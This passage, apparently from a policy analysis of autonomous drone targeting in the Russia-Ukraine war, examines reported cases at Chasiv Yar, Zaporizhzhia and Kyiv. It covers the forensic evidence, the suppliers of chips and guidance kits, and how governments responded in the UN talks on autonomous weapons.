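Jamming is the main reason drones use terminal guidance. A pilot can fly a small drone for kilometres and then lose the signal just before impact, where jammers are strongest. Jamming matters less when the guidance software can lock on from farther away. According to CSIS, the distance at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

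CSIS reported that guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, and could train a soldier to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

The figures are rough. Eight or nine drones per target implies a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which fits the lower range. But CSIS put the improvement at three to four times, while its own ranges imply three and a half to eight. Many interviewees also worked for companies that make such systems, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, since losing the signal at the end of the flight does not affect a drone that no longer needs it.

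Even so, few drones had the software at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that AI had not yet transformed the war, although it noted that both armies had been working increasingly on machine vision since at least mid-2023. CSIS had also concluded earlier that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but its study focused on which tasks AI already did well.

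By 2026 both armies had taken autonomous targeting further. Ukraine announced in June that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports the defence ministry's claim that the system automated 95 percent of the engagement. According to Odessa Journal, an operator watches the incoming threats, selects one and authorises the attack. This remaining human role matters most for prohibitions on autonomous targeting. The target was also a machine, so the case is very different from a drone that hunts soldiers.

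Russian weapons can also lock onto targets automatically and keep going after they lose contact with an operator, according to a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN. Current hit rates may be higher or lower than the CSIS figures, because each side adapts to the other. In October, Maksym Savanevskyi explained for the Ukrainian site LB.ua why jamming can become ineffective against AI guidance and how dummy targets can help counter it. The article's title includes the claim that nobody can now stop the development.

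### The test near Chasiv Yar

The only public account of Ukrainian drones autonomously selecting and killing people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. New Scientist published it on 10 June 2026 in an article by Matthew Sparkes, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Many other outlets then repeated his account, but their reports add no evidence.

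Kokhanovskyy said that in about mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which the software was meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), adds that the drones cut their communications link. As a result, nobody watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, crews sent piloted drones afterwards and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

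The deaths are therefore an inference. On a front line full of artillery and other drones, something else could have killed the people found dead later, although a commander who knew what the area looked like before the launch could have ruled out some other explanations. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, which will need a person only at the last step, and that he thinks Ukraine's rules should change.

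On the other hand, he was admitting to something his own government says it does not do, and companies seldom invent such admissions. After losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister in the summer of 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested full autonomy. This partly confirms the general point, though it is not clear that he meant the same test.

If the account is accurate, the test clearly meets the definition of autonomous targeting, because people chose an area and a time and the software chose whom to attack. The software also seems to have done very little to distinguish legitimate targets from other people, since Kokhanovskyy described a mode in which "everything will be dead". Such an attack can be lawful only if everyone in the area is a legitimate target, and the people launching the drones have to know this beforehand. Near Chasiv Yar in 2024 they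 may well have known it, but a drone in that mode would not recognise a surrendering soldier or a resident who had stayed behind.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza (2026). The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation based on information from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team.

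Five days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military technology specialist then advising the defence ministry, had said that a pilotless version of the Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site. The Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed his claim under a headline that presented it as fact. In September it reported him as saying that Molniya drones searched for and struck targets by themselves.

According to Kramer, Russian operators sent the drone to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was to pick the object to hit, most probably a propane tank, because its makers had trained it to recognise them. The drone never got there because, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it failed to manoeuvre around a building on the way. So the software chose a tank, and the three people died because the drone flew badly.

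That makes the case harder to classify than most coverage suggested. Under the understanding that In den Bosch put on record in Geneva two months later, the tanks at one gas station could count as a group that people had picked out themselves, so Russia could say that its planners had chosen them. By his capability test, however, the Molniya is an autonomous weapon however its crew used it that day, since a drone that recognises propane tanks could presumably search a whole district for them if its operators gave it a larger area.

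Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the system to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians. Both descriptions can be true, since a narrow tool can still make the final choice of target.

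Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous Molniya drones at fuel pumps and tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. A gas station that serves civilians is a civilian object, and people chose to attack it. A pilot who steered a drone into the same tank would also have broken the rule against attacking civilian objects. The case is therefore better evidence that an army willing to attack civilian sites will also use autonomous weapons to do so than that these weapons kill civilians through targeting errors.

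### Jammed drones over Kyiv

In early December 2026 Russia sent jet-powered attack drones at Kyiv in daylight. On 2 December one burned more than ten cars beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy opposite. The next day another hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the 2 December drones used an autonomous guidance system.

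What that system decided is much less clear than at Zaporizhzhia. These drones normally fly to a place someone chose in advance, and software that matches camera images to stored ones can replace satellite navigation without choosing a target. The dispute is about what a drone does after Ukrainian jamming knocks it off course. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, told the Financial Times that the standard program keeps such a drone looking for a target "while it has fuel", and that with another setting it strikes anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports the same warning.

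Those two settings raise different objections. A drone that keeps searching and picks a substitute target is targeting autonomously. If the drone instead dives on whatever lies below it, it selects no target, and the objection is that the attacker cannot direct it at a military objective. Existing law already forbids such attacks, and the experts' draft of December 2025 would too.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted roughly 60 to 65 jet drones sent at Kyiv in 48 hours. He thinks Russia is using the city as a test range and that residents' videos show its engineers what the drones hit. The daylight attacks give his view some support because cameras work better in daylight, but such attacks also frighten people and exhaust air defences, and nobody outside Russia has seen its plans for the strikes. Even Luzghin describes the technology as terminal guidance. No one has published an analysis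 of the wreckage, so the Kyiv strikes are the least well supported of the reported cases.

| Case | What people decided | What the software reportedly decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance, both armies | The individual target | The path to it | Strong: interviews, purchases, captured drones |
| Interceptor, Kharkiv region, 2026 | Which drone to attack, and when | Nearly all the rest | Fairly strong: ministry's announcement of a trial |
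| Test near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | The area | Whom and what to attack | Weak to moderate: one company head, bodies seen later |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | The gas station | Which object to hit there | Moderate to strong: wreckage, but Ukraine read the software |
| Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | Presumably a place or building | Possibly a new target after jamming | Weak: officials' and analysts' statements |

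### What investigators can read from a drone

An investigator who finds bomblets from a cluster shell knows that someone used a banned type of weapon, and can often identify the maker from the markings. But a drone with a targeting program looks like one without it, so the investigator has to reconstruct how the target was chosen.

The Ukrainian team at Zaporizhzhia identified autonomous targeting in stages. It first found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them by radio. Then it found small Nvidia computers on board. Either finding alone would have fitted a drone that only flew to preset coordinates by matching landmarks, and stored terrain images confirmed that these drones did navigate that way. The decisive evidence was the code, which listed the kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

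In Libya, the Kargu-2's manual mode left open whether a person or the drone selected the targets. A drone with no link to a pilot has no manual mode, so it must have made the final selection itself unless a crew had marked the tanks before launch, which the list of object types makes unlikely.

Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware. New York Times reporters saw debris from two drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia identified the model from the pictures. The account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, and no independent laboratory has published a check. The investigation also depended on the luck that some drones failed to explode and on Russian carelessness in leaving the memory unencrypted.

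Inspectors may learn less from the next drones. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, and the same encryption would stop an inspector. Ukraine gets some of its weapons from states that want rules on autonomous targeting, yet its software is harder to examine than Russia's. If Russia responds to the publicity by encrypting its own software, the Zaporizhzhia case could turn out to be unusually well documented. Even with encrypted software, testers could put an intact drone in front of different objects and watch how it reacts.

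It is even harder to establish which settings a weapon used. The same program may be able to search an area, wait for approval or follow a pilot's mark, depending on a single stored value. Someone can change that value just before launch, and the wreckage need not show who did. Mako points out that an attack without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video. With terminal guidance, there is normally a pilot who remembers what he marked. With full autonomy, the best witness is likely to be whoever prepared the mission, who also has the most reason to keep quiet.

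### Who supplies Russia

The computers in the Molniyas are Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Kramer that it sells them to students, developers and startups but not in Russia, and that resellers stock them widely. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) concludes that it is hard to deny technology to an adversary.

Others had found the same modules earlier. United24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* describes one that guided a Shahed over the last stretch of its flight and mentions another in a Russian drone called the V2U. Analysts in the article say the V2U also used its module for terminal guidance, while Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets itself. Specialists on the same side thus described the same drone's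 computer as doing quite different jobs, so claims based only on a drone's hardware call for caution.

The Shahed is an Iranian drone, but Russia now builds its own version, and by 2025 observers thought that Iran was sending only parts. The analysts who examined the Shahed with the Nvidia module thought it possible that Iran was again sending complete drones, for the first time since 2023. If so, Iran supplied a weapon with terminal guidance. Iran has admitted only to sending a small number of drones before the full-scale invasion.

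The Molfar study notes that Chinese-made boards can do the same work as Western ones, and it argues that the remaining step to full autonomy no longer depends on technology. It also suggests that Russia would want to take that step because a pilot needs a long-distance link, such as a satellite network, to hit a moving target far behind the front, while a drone that searches for targets on its own does not. The study adds that even an error rate of 25 percent would not matter to an army with enough cheap drones. That may be true for an army that counts only destroyed targets, but the misdirected drones would hit whatever else was in the area.

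An American company made a computer, a reseller sold it, and Russian engineers trained it. Russia also supplied the list of targets itself. Neither a transfer ban nor an assistance clause would easily cover such a sale. None of these transfers involved a sponsor handing over a prohibited weapon.

### Who supplies Ukraine

Western governments and companies have helped Ukraine more directly and more openly. In July 2025 Auterion, an American company with German and Swiss offices, announced it would deliver 33,000 drone guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. Once a pilot has locked onto a target, the kit lets the drone follow it. Helsing, a German company, has supplied thousands of attack drones. Resilience Media reports that Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for coordinating groups of drones in combat, raised 15 million dollars, the largest publicly announced investment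 in a Ukrainian defence technology company since 2022. Other governments, including those of Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands, pay for drones built in Ukrainian factories.

Ukraine also depends on states that are neutral or on Russia's side. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine was becoming self-sufficient except in chips and electronics, and bought whatever American and Chinese parts it could afford. Ukraine began building its own supply chain mainly because China restricted sales of key drone parts to it.

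In December 2024, Helsing advertised its HX-2 drone as able to search for and engage targets without a signal, and said that a person would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. According to the Molfar study, a system with a person in the loop waits for an operator to approve the attack, while a system with a person on the loop can select and attack targets by itself as an operator watches and may intervene. Helsing's promise allows either arrangement, and the second meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

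The table lists what governments have said in the UN talks alongside any conditions they are publicly known to have attached to arms transfers. Secret contracts may contain other conditions.

| Government | Position in the talks | What reaches the war | Publicly known condition on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules; says the law already requires human judgement | Guidance kits and other arms for Ukraine; resold American chips for Russia | None; the Pentagon's own directive covers its own forces |
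| Germany | Wants an "international instrument"; wants transfers kept in the talks | Helsing's drones and money for Ukraine | None from the government; only the maker's promise |
| Norway | Wants prohibitions and regulations | Money for drones for Ukraine | None |
| China | Would ban only a narrow class of weapons | Parts for both armies | None; its export rules concern military use |
| Iran | Abstained in the 2023 vote | Drone designs and parts for Russia | None |

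Norway comes closest to the case that worries critics of arms supply, since it calls for prohibitions on autonomous targeting while paying for weapons whose software it may not control. But calling this hypocrisy would be unfair on present evidence, because Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target, nearly all the drones Norway pays for have a pilot, and nobody has connected Norwegian money to a system that selects people as targets.

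CSIS describes Ukrainian targeting software as separate modules that companies can fit to many kinds of drone, and that they update often. A government that pays for an ordinary drone might therefore learn only months later, or never, that a unit has added a module that searches for soldiers. Conditions that cover only the drone as supplied would miss this, so they would also have to cover what the recipient installs later and require the recipient to report it.

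### Ukraine as a supplier

In September 2025 Zelensky announced that Ukraine would allow controlled exports of weapons made beyond its army's needs, and Britain has agreed to manufacture a Ukrainian-designed interceptor drone. The announced terms protect Ukraine's own supply and keep its technology away from Russia, but they do not restrict autonomous targeting. No export of a system that selects human targets is publicly known.

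Data may matter more, because Ukrainian drones have filmed more combat than any other army's and engineers can train targeting software on the footage. In January 2026 Fedorov, then newly in office, said that Ukraine would let allies train AI models on the footage. CSIS had already described an arrangement in which the military filters its data and lets companies train models on it in a protected environment.

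Such an arrangement protects the footage but does much less to control the models trained on it, since a company that trains a model there presumably wants to use it elsewhere. A model that helps a pilot recognise Russian infantry can also identify targets for a drone with no pilot. An ally that acquired a model this way would have received the most important part of an autonomous weapon from Ukraine, which started out as the recipient of arms and whose own rules forbid full autonomy.

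In June, Fedorov said the next step was "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", as translated in dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He told the New York Times that autonomous weapons were "the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that had them (reported by razomua.media). The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* (2026) reports that he aimed to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. After his dismissal, he insisted that the strategy would continue (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

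### How governments reacted

People who think that supplying weapons to others weakens a prohibition would expect Ukraine's supporters to condemn the Russian drones and excuse the Ukrainian test. Those who think prohibitions survive violations would expect the governments accused to deny or justify their actions, and others to protest. If the rule depends on what states do, we would expect most governments to say little about either case and keep buying such weapons.

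Other governments have so far mostly been silent about autonomous targeting in the war. No government is known to have publicly objected to the test near Chasiv Yar or asked Kyiv to explain it. Ukrainian officers condemned the attack at Zaporizhzhia, and Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, called the technology "a risk for the whole world". But other states are not known to have protested jointly, as they did in November over Russia's use of gas. After the strikes on Kyiv, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and France accused Russia of choosing escalation. Both were reacting to attacks near embassies and government buildings, and neither mentioned how the drones found their targets.

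Governments said less about autonomy for reasons that do not imply approval. They have no treaty on it to cite, as they do on gas, and what is known about the Ukrainian test comes from one man's account. How a drone chooses its target can also seem minor when, according to UN monitors, 372 civilians died in government-held Ukraine in October alone. Kyiv's most urgent request to its partners in December was for air defence (Shandra, 2026, *Russia “terrorizes Kyiv” with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*).

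Ukraine's behaviour fits two of the views. Officially, it still treats human control as a rule. Mako notes that the government has not confirmed the test, says it fields no system that selects and attacks targets on its own, and has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Price would see this as evidence of a norm, since a government that saw nothing wrong with the test would have less reason not to confirm it.

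However, Kokhanovskyy has openly called for different rules, and Fedorov has described machines that find and destroy targets as the way to win. Neither argued that a person had been in control or that the emergency justified an exception. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call this a dispute over the validity of the prohibition, and it is taking place in Ukraine, whose survival most of the suppliers want to secure.

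Other states could have responded at the November conference in Geneva, since both cases had been public for months, but it ended with a mandate that no longer mentioned prohibitions. The drones did not cause that result, because the United States and Russia had taken their positions before either case. However, delegates could no longer excuse it by saying that such weapons were hypothetical.
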